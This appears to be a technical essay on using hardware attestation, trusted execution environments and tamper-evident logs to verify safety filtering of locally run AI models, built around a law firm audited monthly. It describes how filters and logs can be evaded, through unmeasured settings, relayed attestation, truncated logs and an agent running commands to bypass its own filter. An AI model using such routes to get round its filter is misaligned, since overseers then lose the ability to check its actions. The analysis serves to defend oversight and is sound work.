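# Can Hardware Attestation and Secure Logs Verify the Oversight of Locally Run AI Models?

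## What would have to be verified, and against whom

A locally run AI model runs on hardware that the user or customer holds, such as a phone, a PC or a server in the customer's own building. Most AI oversight was developed for models that a provider runs in a data centre and customers reach over the internet. There, the provider can apply a safety filter (a program, often a second model, that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them) to every customer's use, and can keep a record of what passes through. When the model runs on somebody else's machine, the provider can't see whether any filtering or recording happens. Engineers have proposed two tools to address this: remote attestation, in which trusted hardware signs a report of the software it loaded, and logs designed to reveal later tampering. Whether these tools are good enough depends on what one wants to verify and who might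 try to interfere.

### A law firm and its auditor

Take a law firm that runs a language model on a workstation in its own office. It has a decent reason to. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, a review of what local models do to safety policy, points out that cloud platforms may log prompts and answers, which for lawyers risks a security breach or even the loss of privilege in court. So the documents stay in the building. A filter screens each answer before a lawyer sees it, the workstation writes a log entry for each request, and once a month an auditor collects the log. (The auditor might work for the model's developer, an insurer or a regulator. It makes little difference here.)

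The demand for such logs is partly legal. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a log format for AI agents, cites the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems automatically record events. Such logs can also be detailed. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) describes a question-answering system on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, that can record the version of its reference material used for each query, the passages it retrieved and their scores, and the results of its checks. A reader can use this record to reconstruct why the system answered or declined to.

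The customer of a hosted model can see only part of how it is run. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a customer of GPT, Claude or Gemini controls the prompt, the context and any guardrails around the call, but not the weights, the model updates or what the provider logs. The provider can watch for suspicious patterns of use and patch a weakness for everyone on the day somebody finds it.

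Nobody outside the law firm can check whether the filter was on at three o'clock on the 12th, whether the model the firm declared has been replaced or retrained, or whether a lawyer in a hurry found a way to query the model directly. The auditor has only a file, up to a month old, from a machine that the firm controls. Watching the machine continuously would answer these questions, but it would also destroy the confidentiality that made the firm choose a local model. Sokhansanj also argues that monitoring personal computers on that scale would be impractical and would violate individual rights. The auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on continuous monitoring and, ideally, doesn't require reading clients' confidential information.

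### Hashes, keys and trusted hardware

The basic tool is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Route Fifty's *Guidelines released for secure use of digital signatures, hashing* (2009), a news item on US federal guidance, explained that people can use this string to assure themselves that a document has not changed. Changing one comma in a contract produces a completely different hash. But computing a hash takes no secret, so someone who edits the law firm's log can compute a new hash for the edited version. A hash stored next to the log on the same disk therefore protects against little besides accidental changes. To protect against deliberate edits, the firm has to either keep a copy of the hash where the editor can't reach it or use a secret key.

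A message authentication code (MAC) is the simpler way to add a key. The glossary entry *message authentication code (MAC)* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a "cryptographic checksum on data that uses a symmetric key", meaning that the same key makes the code and checks it. Anyone who can check the firm's log can therefore also forge it, and so can anyone who copies the key off the workstation. A digital signature is made with a private key and checked with a public key. The public key can't sign, so the auditor doesn't have to keep it secret. *Message authentication*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, adds that signatures provide non-repudiation, meaning that the signer can't later claim another key holder made the signature, because nobody else was supposed to have the private key.

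Neither tool helps much if the firm's system administrator can read the private key from the disk. The administrator can then change an entry and sign it again, and the false record will have a valid signature. The key therefore has to be stored where the administrator cannot read it.

That is the purpose of a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor meant to run code that the rest of the machine cannot read or change. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that data stays encrypted in ordinary memory. The processor decrypts it only for the protected program and encrypts it again on the way out. Some TEEs hold a single program, while others, called confidential virtual machines, hold a whole operating system. Their makers intend confidential virtual machines to withstand a hostile administrator.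 *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), an industry guide from the Confidential Computing Consortium, lists system administrators and the hypervisor (the software that creates and manages virtual machines) among the threats these machines protect against. The law firm could put both its filter and its log-signing key inside a TEE.

The auditor still has to know that the TEE loaded the right filter. When the TEE starts, trusted hardware or firmware computes a measurement, which is a hash of the code and settings loaded into the TEE. It then signs a report containing the measurement, using an attestation key, which is a secret key held in the hardware and certified by the vendor. The auditor compares the measurement with the one the approved filter should produce. The vendor's certificate matters as much as the signature. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria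 Z, 2026) notes that without the certificate, the auditor knows only that the hash was signed with some key.

A small experiment shows that these parts do different jobs. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a filter for an AI agent inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud. They attached a signed report to the agent's answers, containing the measurement of the filter program and a hash of the question and answer. When they changed a line of the filter's code, the measurement failed to match in all 10 trials. When they changed a random byte of the report, the signature check failed in all 100 trials. When they changed the answer after the fact, the hash failed to match, also in all 100 trials. One would expect these results if the cryptography works at all, so they are more a check that the system functions than a test of its security.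 They also depend on trusting Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the keys, an assumption Jin and colleagues state openly.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In the law firm's case, it includes the processor, the vendor's firmware, the filter program and whatever else runs inside the TEE. If the design works, it excludes the workstation's ordinary operating system and the person who administers it. "Trusted" here means that the guarantee depends on a component, even if nobody has shown that the component is trustworthy.

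The law firm's workstation is a slightly optimistic example. ANSSI observes that manufacturers now restrict confidential-computing features to their server products, so the workstation would need a server-grade processor.

### Four adversaries

Any of four parties might mislead the auditor, deliberately or accidentally. They differ mainly in what they can access.

| Adversary | Physical access | Administrator rights |
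|---|---|---|
| The device's owner (the law firm) | Yes, at any hour | Yes |
| A company that operates devices for others | Yes for a cloud host; often no for a remote IT contractor | Yes |
| An outside intruder | No, short of burglary or theft | None at first; a successful break-in may bring them |
| The AI agent whose actions the log records | No | Whatever its account has, or whatever it manages to obtain |

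Vendors built most of this technology to protect the operating company, such as a bank that rents a server from a cloud provider and doesn't want the provider's staff reading its data. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from the US research organisation, accordingly treats the cloud host's operating system as hostile but assumes that the provider's guards and locked doors prevent physical attacks. It also notes that adversaries often have physical access to embedded devices. ANSSI says that hardware vendors explicitly put physical attacks out of scope, and that a customer who fears targeted attacks by a cloud provider should either find a provider it trusts or use its own hardware, with physical protection.

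If that advice is applied to the law firm, the auditor is in the position of the cloud customer, hoping for untampered results from a machine someone else controls, and the firm is in the position of the cloud provider. But the auditor can't solve the problem by using their own hardware, because the scheme is supposed to work on a machine the firm owns. The owner is a much harder adversary to defend against than a cloud administrator, for whom the case for the technology is strongest, so success in a data centre doesn't automatically carry over.

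An owner who wants to alter the log may not have misused the model. Filters are often too broad, and a criminal lawyer has good reasons to ask about crimes. The lawyer might switch the filter off to finish a brief, forget to turn it back on, and later want to hide the lapse. PALA-1, a log format designed for AI systems that are cut off from any outside service, offers little protection against such an owner. Sparysh and Verteletskyi (2026) concede in *PALA-1* that the format gives no defence against an owner who holds both the key and the anchor (a copy of the log's latest hash kept outside the log), a configuration they call self-diagnostics.

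An intruder is easier to deal with than a dishonest owner in one respect, because the log entries written before the break-in are trustworthy and worth protecting. A designer can try to ensure that a thief who steals today's key still can't rewrite last week's entries. A dishonest owner had control before the first entry was written, so there may never have been a trustworthy period to protect.

Unlike the other possible adversaries, the agent is software that cannot physically tamper with the machine, and its own activity is the subject of the log. But an agent that can run commands may be able to interfere with its own supervision. In Jin and colleagues' system, the TEE measures the filter but not the agent, and they warn that an agent able to execute arbitrary commands inside the protected area could bypass the filter. They suggest admitting only prompts and other material that the machine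 cannot execute. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* recommends treating an agent's output as untrusted input and having an ordinary rule-following program outside the model decide which actions go ahead.

An agent's actions can go unlogged without any bad intent. Sparysh and Verteletskyi report that their recorder logs no tool call when a client program arranges tool use with the model in free text and then runs the tools itself, because no structured call reaches the recorder. Calling the agent an adversary only means that the scheme shouldn't depend on its good behaviour.

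The table leaves out the hardware manufacturer because every scheme of this kind has to trust it. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new key, could in principle produce valid reports for any software without having the chip.

### Six premises

The law firm wants the auditor to conclude that the model ran only under the approved filter all month and that the log shows what happened. That conclusion is justified only if six things are true.

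1. **The hardware reports truthfully which software it loaded.** MITRE simply assumes this: its framework sees only what the TEE reports, and cannot detect forged measurements if the silicon itself is compromised. See "What a remote attestation report proves", "Published breaks of trusted hardware" and, for consumer devices, "Phones, PCs and cameras in their owners' hands".

2. **The report covers everything that affects the filter, and every request passes through it.** A settings file outside the measurement could turn the filter off and leave the hash unchanged. There is a lot to cover, too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* counts a search index, a ranker, a cache and guardrail classifiers among the parts around a model, each with its own version and its own ways to fail. See "Whether the safety filter is complete, always used and effective".

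3. **The filter catches what it should.** Jin and colleagues could prove that their filter ran, but on a public set of test conversations the filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged only 54% of the unsafe ones. The same section deals with this.

4. **Nobody can alter existing log entries unnoticed.** See "Forward-secure logs and the entries already written".

5. **The auditor receives the whole log.** Someone who deletes the last fifty entries leaves a shorter log in which everything still fits together. See "Whether a log read late is complete".

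6. **Nobody also runs the model somewhere outside the scheme.** The firm might have a second copy on a laptop. It might not even need the laptop, since Gloria Z notes that a hypervisor can start a second, unmonitored virtual machine beside the attested one. See "Edge deployments where the provider controls the weights" and "Open-weight models", the latter being models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with or without a filter.

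Gloria Z, writing about treaties between states, uses a coarser division, which requires declarations about AI workloads to be accurate, compliant with the policy and complete. The finer division is useful because the premises can fail separately, and different adversaries threaten different ones. An intruder with a stolen key threatens the fourth. The owner would probably find the sixth easiest to undermine, because that requires no attack on the hardware. The fourth is also of little use without the first two. Sparysh and Verteletskyi say of their own format that the chain of hashes proves that the system recorded an event and that nobody changed the record, but not that the event happened.

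### Preventing and detecting

The premises also mix two kinds of protection. A TEE is supposed to prevent interference, for example by stopping the administrator from reading the signing key. A log only lets someone detect interference later, if they check it.

Some interference cannot be prevented, because whoever runs the machine can always switch it off or unplug the network. MITRE accepts that no cryptography can force a compromised reporting program to send a warning, so it uses a timer instead. If no fresh signed report arrives within a set period, the checker assumes there has been interference. On a server that is always online, the timer allows interference to be detected quickly. The law firm's workstation, however, is designed to go a month at a time without reporting, so the auditor can't infer anything from its silence. Microsoft says more generally that disconnected deployments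 cannot rely on live detection or on revoking permissions remotely, and have to enforce their rules locally.

If a harmful answer goes out on the 2nd of the month while the filter is off, an auditor who checks the log on the 30th will learn of it only then, even if the log is perfect. How useful this late detection is depends on who was responsible. A law firm can still be found and has a licence and a reputation to lose, whereas an intruder will probably be gone.

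## What a remote attestation report proves

Remote attestation follows much the same steps on every brand of hardware, and each step rules out a particular lie but not others.

### The parties to an attestation

The usual vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. (RFC 9334 isn't itself a standard. It is an informational document that defines roles and messages, and it leaves the actual protocols to others.)

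The *attester* is the machine whose state is in question. It produces evidence, a set of claims about itself. A *verifier* checks the evidence, and a *relying party* uses the result to decide something, such as whether to let a laptop onto a company network. An *endorser*, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to produce reliable evidence. A *reference value provider* supplies the values that good evidence should match.

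In the law firm's case, the workstation is the attester, the chipmaker is the endorser, and the filter's developer would probably supply the reference values. The auditor is the relying party and can either act as verifier too or leave the checking to a service such as Intel Trust Authority. Using Intel's service is convenient, but Intel then both vouches for the chip and evaluates the chip's evidence.

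### One attestation, step by step

AMD's SEV-SNP, a technology for confidential virtual machines, is a good worked example because Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe the whole procedure in *AMD SEV-SNP*.

It begins with a measured start-up. A small separate processor on the AMD chip, called the Secure Processor, starts before the main cores. As it loads the virtual machine into memory, it updates a running hash for each page (a small block of memory):

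new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Because each digest feeds into the next, the final value changes if anyone alters a byte of measured content, moves a page to another address or loads the pages in another order. In a typical set-up, the final value covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel and its start-up settings, a first bundle of files and the initial state of the processor. It doesn't cover anything the machine loads afterwards, such as programs on a disk or code from the network.

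The auditor then sends a challenge, a random number called a nonce. The virtual machine puts the nonce into a 64-byte field that the Secure Processor will include in its signed report. If the right nonce comes back under a valid signature, the hardware must have signed the report after the auditor sent the nonce, so the report can't be an old one replayed. Birkholz and colleagues also describe using a signed timestamp, but many TEEs have no clock of their own and can't rely on an outside one.

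The report is about a kilobyte long. Besides the measurement and the 64 bytes, it lists firmware versions, usually an identifier for the chip, and settings such as whether the virtual machine permits debugging. The hypervisor carries the request for the report but can't read or change that request, because the virtual machine and the Secure Processor share encryption keys.

The verifier next checks the certificate chain. The chip derives its signing key from the firmware version and secrets fused into the silicon at the factory, so the key differs between chips and changes after a firmware update. An intermediate AMD key signs the certificate for that key, and AMD's root key signs the certificate for the intermediate key. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy of the root certificate, since someone who controls the network could substitute a false one. The verifier should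 also check AMD's list of revoked certificates.

All this establishes only that a genuine AMD chip produced the report. The auditor still has to compare the measurement with the reference value for the approved filter, check the nonce, refuse firmware with known flaws and make sure debugging is off. The checking software also needs care, because it reads files from a machine that may be hostile. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustMee* that existing verifiers rely on large C and C++ libraries, including OpenSSL, whose certificate-reading code has had flaws that let attackers run their own programs. Their design confines that code to a sandbox, so a bug there could still produce a wrong verdict but wouldn't let an attacker take over the verifier.

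The last step is deciding whether to trust the machine. An auditor might simply record this decision in a file, but a designer can also make the system enforce it. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that rents out AI servers owned by anonymous strangers. The platform sends each owner a virtual machine with an encrypted disk, and a key server releases the disk key only if the attestation succeeds. A machine with a modified kernel therefore never finishes starting. The law firm could use the same method to prevent some tampering as well as detect it, but the workstation would then need to connect to the key server at every start-up.

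### The proof-of-guardrail protocol

The filtering experiment by Jin and colleagues applies this machinery to single answers. The developer of an AI agent wants to show users that a public filter checked each answer, without revealing the agent. The protocol, which they call proof-of-guardrail, goes like this:

1. The developer publishes a program *f*, which contains the filter and handles everything that goes into or out of the agent. The TEE loads *f* and records its measurement *m*.
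2. The developer loads the private agent into *f* as a secret input. The TEE doesn't measure the agent.
3. A user sends an input *x*. The program runs the agent under the filter and obtains a response *r*.
4. The program computes a commitment, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and asks the TEE for a signed document containing *m* and *d*.
5. The user receives *r* and the document, and checks three things.

| The user's check | What it excludes | What it leaves possible |
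|---|---|---|
| The signature leads back to the TEE platform's certificate | The developer wrote or edited the document | The platform measured wrongly, or someone stole its key |
| *m* matches the hash of the published *f* | The developer removed or changed the filter | *f* has a flaw, or the agent finds a way around it |
| *d* matches Hash(*x*, *r*) | Someone changed the answer after it left *f*, or attached a document from a different exchange | The filter wrongly approved *r* |

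On its own, *d* proves very little, because any program inside a TEE can have the hardware sign any hash. The user can believe *d* only because *m* identifies the program as *f* and the public source code of *f* shows that it computes *d* from the real input and the filtered response. If the source were secret, the user could verify the signature but would not know what *d* represented.

The commitment contains no nonce. The input partly serves the same purpose, because a document for one question fails the check for another. But if a user repeats an earlier user's question, they could receive the old answer with its old document, and every check would pass. This hardly matters to a chatbot's user, because the filter did approve that answer at some point. It would matter to an auditor who wants to know whether the filter was running this month, so an auditor's version would need a challenge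 as well.

In the experiment, *f* also sent its requests to the filter model, Llama Guard 3, through an outside service. The measurement therefore covered the instruction to consult the model, but not the model. Jin and colleagues are open about this and leave it to the user to decide whether to trust the service. A law firm that wants its documents to stay in the building would have to run the filter model inside the measured area. (For speed and accuracy, see "Whether the safety filter is complete, always used and effective".)

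### What the different TEEs isolate

The term TEE covers hardware that protects quite different things.

| Technology | What it isolates | What it can attest |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One process | The program loaded into it |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Its state at launch, plus later additions to runtime registers |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Its state at launch |
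| Arm TrustZone | A "secure world" with its own small operating system | Nothing by itself; the device maker has to add attestation |
| Nvidia confidential computing | The GPU's protected memory and its link to the processor | The GPU's identity, firmware and settings |

SGX has the smallest trusted computing base, but programmers have to write or adapt software for it, and Gloria Z notes that early versions had little memory. A confidential virtual machine runs ordinary software unchanged, at the price of a whole operating system that has to be free of serious flaws. TrustZone is the odd one out. As *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (2022) explains, it isolates software but has no built-in way to prove to anyone else what that software is. ("Phones, PCs and cameras in their owners' hands" takes up what this means for phones.)

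Intel's TDX attestation depends on SGX, so the two technologies are less independent than the table suggests. According to *PAL*M* (2026), a TDX processor first authenticates a virtual machine's measurements with a MAC, which a remote auditor can't check without the secret key. An Intel program running in an SGX enclave (a protected process) then signs a final report that the auditor can check, and another Intel enclave certifies that program's key (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, *Proof of Cloud*, 2025). A stolen SGX key can therefore undermine both technologies.

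Large language models usually run on GPUs, so protecting only the main processor would leave most of the computation unprotected. Nvidia's confidential mode works only alongside a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how the GPU and the virtual machine establish trust on Nvidia's H100. Each GPU has an identity key fused into it at the factory. It derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses that key to sign a report of 64 measurement records. A program inside the virtual machine checks the report's certificates, asks an Nvidia server whether any have been revoked, and compares the records with reference values that Nvidia publishes. A workstation that stays offline for a month would have to rely on saved copies of the revocation data and reference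 values.

So far, only the virtual machine has verified that the GPU is genuine. The remote auditor needs the GPU's report linked to the processor's. Patidar and colleagues put the GPU report and some details of the machine into the user-data field of the TDX report, so that one Intel-backed signature covers everything. That field holds only 64 bytes, so the standard way to commit to anything longer is to put its hash there. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, instead includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report and has a central service check it alongside the processor's. Both approaches depend on the processor's side of the system. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the confidential virtual machine effectively defeats the GPU's protection as well, because the virtual machine holds the sensitive data and configures the GPU.

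The protection also depends on the GPU's generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts traffic to the CPU but not its own memory or the direct links between H100s, and that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. Nvidia's scheme also requires data-centre parts. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports that it doesn't cover consumer Blackwell cards, so a law firm that bought a gaming card to run its language model couldn't attest the card this way.

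### Approved code can still behave badly

A measurement identifies code but does not show that the code is trustworthy. Asad and colleagues note that if a virtual machine contains a back door, the hardware will still report that machine's hash correctly.

Suppose the law firm's approved filter has a bug that makes it skip any answer longer than ten pages. The workstation loads the approved version, so the measurement matches every month, but the longer answers go out unchecked. The auditor has correctly learned from the attestation which filter the firm ran, but would need to test the filter to find the bug.

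A dishonest developer can exploit the same gap. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent whose developer works out how to get misleading advice past the filter, then shows users a valid proof that the filter ran. Publishing the filter's source makes this easier, because the developer can practise against an exact copy. But the user needs that source to interpret *m*, and I don't think any choice of hardware resolves this conflict.

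### The report describes how the machine started

Suppose the workstation starts at 9:00 with the approved filter. At 9:40 an intruder uses a flaw in the operating system to alter the running filter in memory. At 10:00 the auditor sends a fresh nonce and gets back a correctly signed report with the expected measurement. The workstation signed the report at 10:00 but took the measurement at 9:00, before the intrusion. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a device may sign a value long after collecting it.

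Frequent attestation doesn't necessarily detect tampering after boot. The machines in Patidar and colleagues' network attest again about every 72 minutes, each time with a new nonce. This shows that the virtual machine is still running on genuine hardware and that its GPUs are still in confidential mode. But the TDX values that the key server compares describe the boot chain, so they stay the same if an intruder later alters a program in memory.

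Designers can extend the measurement beyond launch. The kernel can hold a hash of the whole file system and check each disk block against it as it reads, so that nobody can swap the filter's file unnoticed. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI inference, includes its configuration file in the launch measurement and has a small start-up program enforce it. TDX also has runtime registers that let software add measurements but not remove them. If the kernel records every program there before running it, a program the intruder starts at 9:40 should leave a trace. But an intruder who already controls the kernel can stop the recording. These methods work well against changed files but much less well against takeovers of running software.

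### A genuine chip may be in the wrong machine

A dishonest owner can mislead an auditor without breaking anything. The law firm could keep an approved machine in a cupboard and an unfiltered one on the lawyers' desks. When the desk machine receives the auditor's challenge, it forwards it to the one in the cupboard and returns the answer. The auditor gets a genuine, fresh report with the right measurement, but it describes the cupboard machine rather than the one the lawyers use.

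Rezabek and colleagues study this kind of relay for cloud servers. A standard report, they argue, certifies what code is running but not where.

The common defence is to tie the report to the connection. The attested software creates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in the report's signed field, so the other party knows that the encrypted connection ends inside the attested machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) treats this link to the endpoint that receives the client's data as a necessary addition to attestation. The defence works for a client who is about to send secrets, because the client cares only about where those secrets go. But an auditor needs to know where the lawyers send their questions, and a secure connection to the cupboard machine doesn't show that.

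A report proves more if the auditor can identify the particular chip that signed it. Birkholz and colleagues allow a verifier to store the keys of specific devices instead of trusting every device a manufacturer makes. An auditor could visit once, record the identifier of the workstation's chip, and then accept reports only from that chip. The auditor would have to refuse reports signed with a type of key that AMD offers cloud companies, because it hides the identifier. Patidar and colleagues tie each virtual machine to an internet address, but computers in one office often share an address, so this might not distinguish a computer in the cupboard from the one on the desk.

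Rezabek and colleagues propose a second source of evidence for cloud customers. The cloud company certifies a Trusted Platform Module, a component that records how the host machine started, and their protocol links this record to the TEE's report to show that both come from the same physical machine. They built the protocol on Google's cloud, and it relies on the cloud company having more to lose than to gain from tampering with its own servers. The law firm under audit runs its own office, so somebody else would have to certify the workstation. Even then, the auditor would know only that the right machine ran the filter, not that the lawyers used that machine.

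### Reproducible builds

The filter's developer might publish its source code along with the reference value, which is the hash that the hardware should report. The auditor can read the source code, but the workstation runs a compiled program, and the auditor can't recover a program's code from its hash. The developer could therefore publish harmless source code with the hash of a program compiled from different code.

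A reproducible build closes this gap. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same program, byte for byte, and therefore the same hash. The auditor, or someone the auditor trusts, can then read the code, compile it and compare its hash with the one in the hardware's report. Asad and colleagues list small things that can change the hash: a timestamp inside the program, a library whose version the developer didn't fix, and a compiler that doesn't always produce the same output.

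*They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether TEE software is reproducible in practice, notes that most end users lack the time and expertise to audit and compile the source code. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a TEE-protected relay for language model requests, with a trusted path of only 851 lines, and suggest that users have their own AI coding agents audit it. In a pilot, they planted ten violations of the relay's security rules. One commercial coding agent found eight and another found all ten. That is encouraging for 851 lines, but a confidential virtual machine with a full operating system and a GPU driver contains far more code, and an attacker's back door may be better hidden than a planted violation.

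There are easier substitutes. A build service such as GitHub Actions can sign a statement that it compiled a given program from given source. AMD's hardware also lets a software owner sign the expected measurement in advance, so a verifier can accept any version the owner approved without tracking each one, which is useful for a filter that changes every week. But in both cases the auditor trusts the signer instead of checking that the program was built from the source.

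When a component's source code is closed, an auditor has to trust the vendor about what it does. Rezabek and colleagues mention that Microsoft's Azure cloud used to run a closed-source support layer beneath the customer's operating system, so outsiders couldn't rebuild it and check its hash. (Microsoft has since released an open-source one, OpenHCL.) Most of Nvidia's confidential-computing code is also closed. If a GPU's measurements match Nvidia's reference values, the auditor learns that the GPU runs firmware Nvidia approved, but still has to rely on Nvidia's account of what that firmware does.

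### Trusting the vendor

Every certificate chain ends with a company. Asad and colleagues write that accepting an AMD report means trusting that AMD put no back door in the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, wrote Secure Processor firmware without exploitable flaws and distributes authentic certificates. They describe this as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one, which seems a good exchange for a bank renting cloud servers.

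Much of this trust concerns what happens in the factory. Birkholz and colleagues explain that if a manufacturer generates a key elsewhere and copies it onto the chip, an unencrypted copy has to exist at some point. Encrypting the key in transit requires another key, which someone must also deliver safely. A chip that generates its own key avoids the copying, but the factory must still ensure that the public key it certifies came from the chip and not from an intruder on the production line.

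Outsiders can inspect very little of the result. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's 16-megabyte control area from the host machine, as a hostile administrator might. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the locations read as zero, as one would hope. Another 1,042 still returned other values, and no public document explains what each one does. They may well be harmless, but nobody outside Nvidia can tell, so Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain them.

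Open hardware is the main reply to this. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, which develop open designs for security chips, and notes that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. The argument is that a security component shared by parties who distrust each other tends to become a public good, as encryption algorithms and operating-system kernels did. Experts anywhere could then look for flaws in the part that measures and signs.

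An open chip design is less reassuring than open software, though, because an auditor can recompile a program and compare hashes but can't remake a chip and compare it with the one in the workstation. Gloria Z concedes that manufacturing and supply chains remain opaque. Publishing the design also doesn't change who holds the keys that certify the chips. To address this, Gloria Z suggests requiring keys from several parties or using physically unclonable functions, which derive a chip's identity from tiny accidental differences between chips.

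How much the vendor problem matters depends on who is being audited. A government might be able to pressure a chipmaker in its own country, and Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors from one country. A law firm could hardly persuade AMD to forge a report to hide that a lawyer switched off a filter. The firm's auditor has more reason to worry about forgery without AMD's help, which researchers have already achieved on one generation of AMD's chips (see "Published breaks of trusted hardware").

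## Whether the safety filter is complete, always used and effective

Even if the workstation's chip is sound and reports exactly what the machine loaded, the auditor could receive valid reports for a month while the machine gave out answers the filter should have blocked. A setting that the attestation doesn't measure might have turned the filter off, the lawyers' software might have bypassed it, or the filter might have checked every answer and missed the bad ones.

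### Measurement completeness

A measurement is complete if it covers everything that can change how the filter behaves. Gloria Z counts feature flags, launch arguments and environment variables (named settings that a program receives when it starts) among these things, and thinks gaps in the measurement are perhaps the most likely way for such a scheme to fail, because someone can exploit them without breaking any cryptography. For the law firm's filter, the measurement would also need to cover the filter model's weights, its instructions and the score above which it blocks an answer. If that score is in an unmeasured file, someone can raise it until the filter never blocks anything, and the hash will still match.

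Even a measurement that includes the model files can fail to distinguish between models. A model is mostly a very long list of numbers, often rounded in local models to save memory. Gloria Z warns that two models that behave differently could get the same hash if the scheme doesn't fix the order of the numbers or checks them too early in loading.

The most detailed public evidence on completeness comes from WhatsApp. Its owner, Meta, built Private Processing, which summarises users' encrypted messages on Meta's servers and is supposed to stop Meta from reading them. Although the service runs in a data centre, Meta's position resembles the law firm's because it owns the machines and wants outsiders to trust what happens inside them. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of confidential virtual machine: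 an orchestrator that receives the messages, a predictor that writes the summary, and an "Output Guard" that checks the summary with a second model.

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for flaws before launch. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Several concern things that the measurement or the related checks left out.

| Gap | What it allowed | Meta's response |
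|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine loaded some settings after the measurement | An insider could make it run malicious code | Fixed: it accepts only certain settings, with restricted values |
| The measurement left out tables describing the machine's hardware | A hostile hypervisor could reach protected memory | Fixed: the measurement now includes the tables' expected hash |
| The service didn't check the GPU's attestation | It could run on an unverified GPU | Fixed: it checks before starting |
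| The check on model and prompt files could fail silently | The service could start anyway | Fixed: a failed check now stops the start-up |
| The hash of model and prompt files left out their names | An insider could rearrange the files without changing the hash | Not fixed |
| Outsiders couldn't rebuild the virtual machines from source | A back door could escape reviewers | Partly fixed |

The first two gaps are the most worrying for an auditor because the attestation would have stayed valid throughout an attack. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits concludes from them that a TEE should either measure each piece of data it loads or treat that data as potentially hostile.

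Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved. All eight unresolved issues are of low or informational severity, but two of the partly resolved ones were of high severity.

One of the low-severity issues would matter more to the law firm than it did to Meta. The service keeps its instructions to its models in separate files, such as one for long conversations and one for short ones. The hash covered the files' contents but not their names, so someone could rename them to make the service use the wrong instructions for a job. Meta replied that these files can't introduce unmeasured code, and that code review and access controls make the attack harder. That is a decent answer if the aim is to keep messages private, but a filter's instructions determine what it blocks, so someone could weaken a filter this way without introducing any code.

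Microsoft similarly distinguishes the runtime (the software environment a model runs in) from the components loaded into it, such as weights, tool descriptions and search indexes. Attestation provides evidence about the runtime, but the components need separate evidence of where they came from and who built them, because an approved runtime can still load a poisoned file.

The auditor can't establish completeness by comparing hashes, because a hash can match even if it leaves out something important. Someone has to check everything the machine loads. Trail of Bits also recommends negative testing, which means supplying bad inputs and broken components to see whether the system rejects them. Meta could afford 12 engineer-weeks of this work before launch, but the developer of a filter for law firms might not be able to, and would have to repeat some of it after each substantial update.

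### Complete mediation

Even a complete measurement shows only what the machine loaded, and a loaded filter might never run. Gloria Z makes this point about programs in general. The law firm might install the approved filter beside its language model but leave the model reachable both through the filter and directly. If the lawyers' document software uses the direct route, the filter will go unused all month even though the attestation is perfect.

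The auditor needs the system to have complete mediation, meaning that no request reaches the model, and no answer leaves it, without passing through the filter. This depends on how the system's parts connect, so the auditor has to examine the program that connects them.

In the proof-of-guardrail experiment, the measured program contained a relay that was the agent's only way to reach a language model. Jin and colleagues also turned off streaming, the word-by-word display of an answer as the model writes it, because it was easier to filter complete answers. (Filters that work during streaming exist, and they say their design is compatible with them.)

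WhatsApp's design splits the work across several machines. The phone verifies the orchestrator, and the orchestrator verifies the predictor and the Output Guard. The phone therefore relies on the orchestrator's code to send each summary to the guard. Hess and colleagues found that after Meta's fixes, a machine would connect only to trusted types of TEE but still couldn't require a particular type. They recommended adding that option to prevent connections to a genuine TEE of the wrong kind, which could be as bad for a filter as connections to a fake one.

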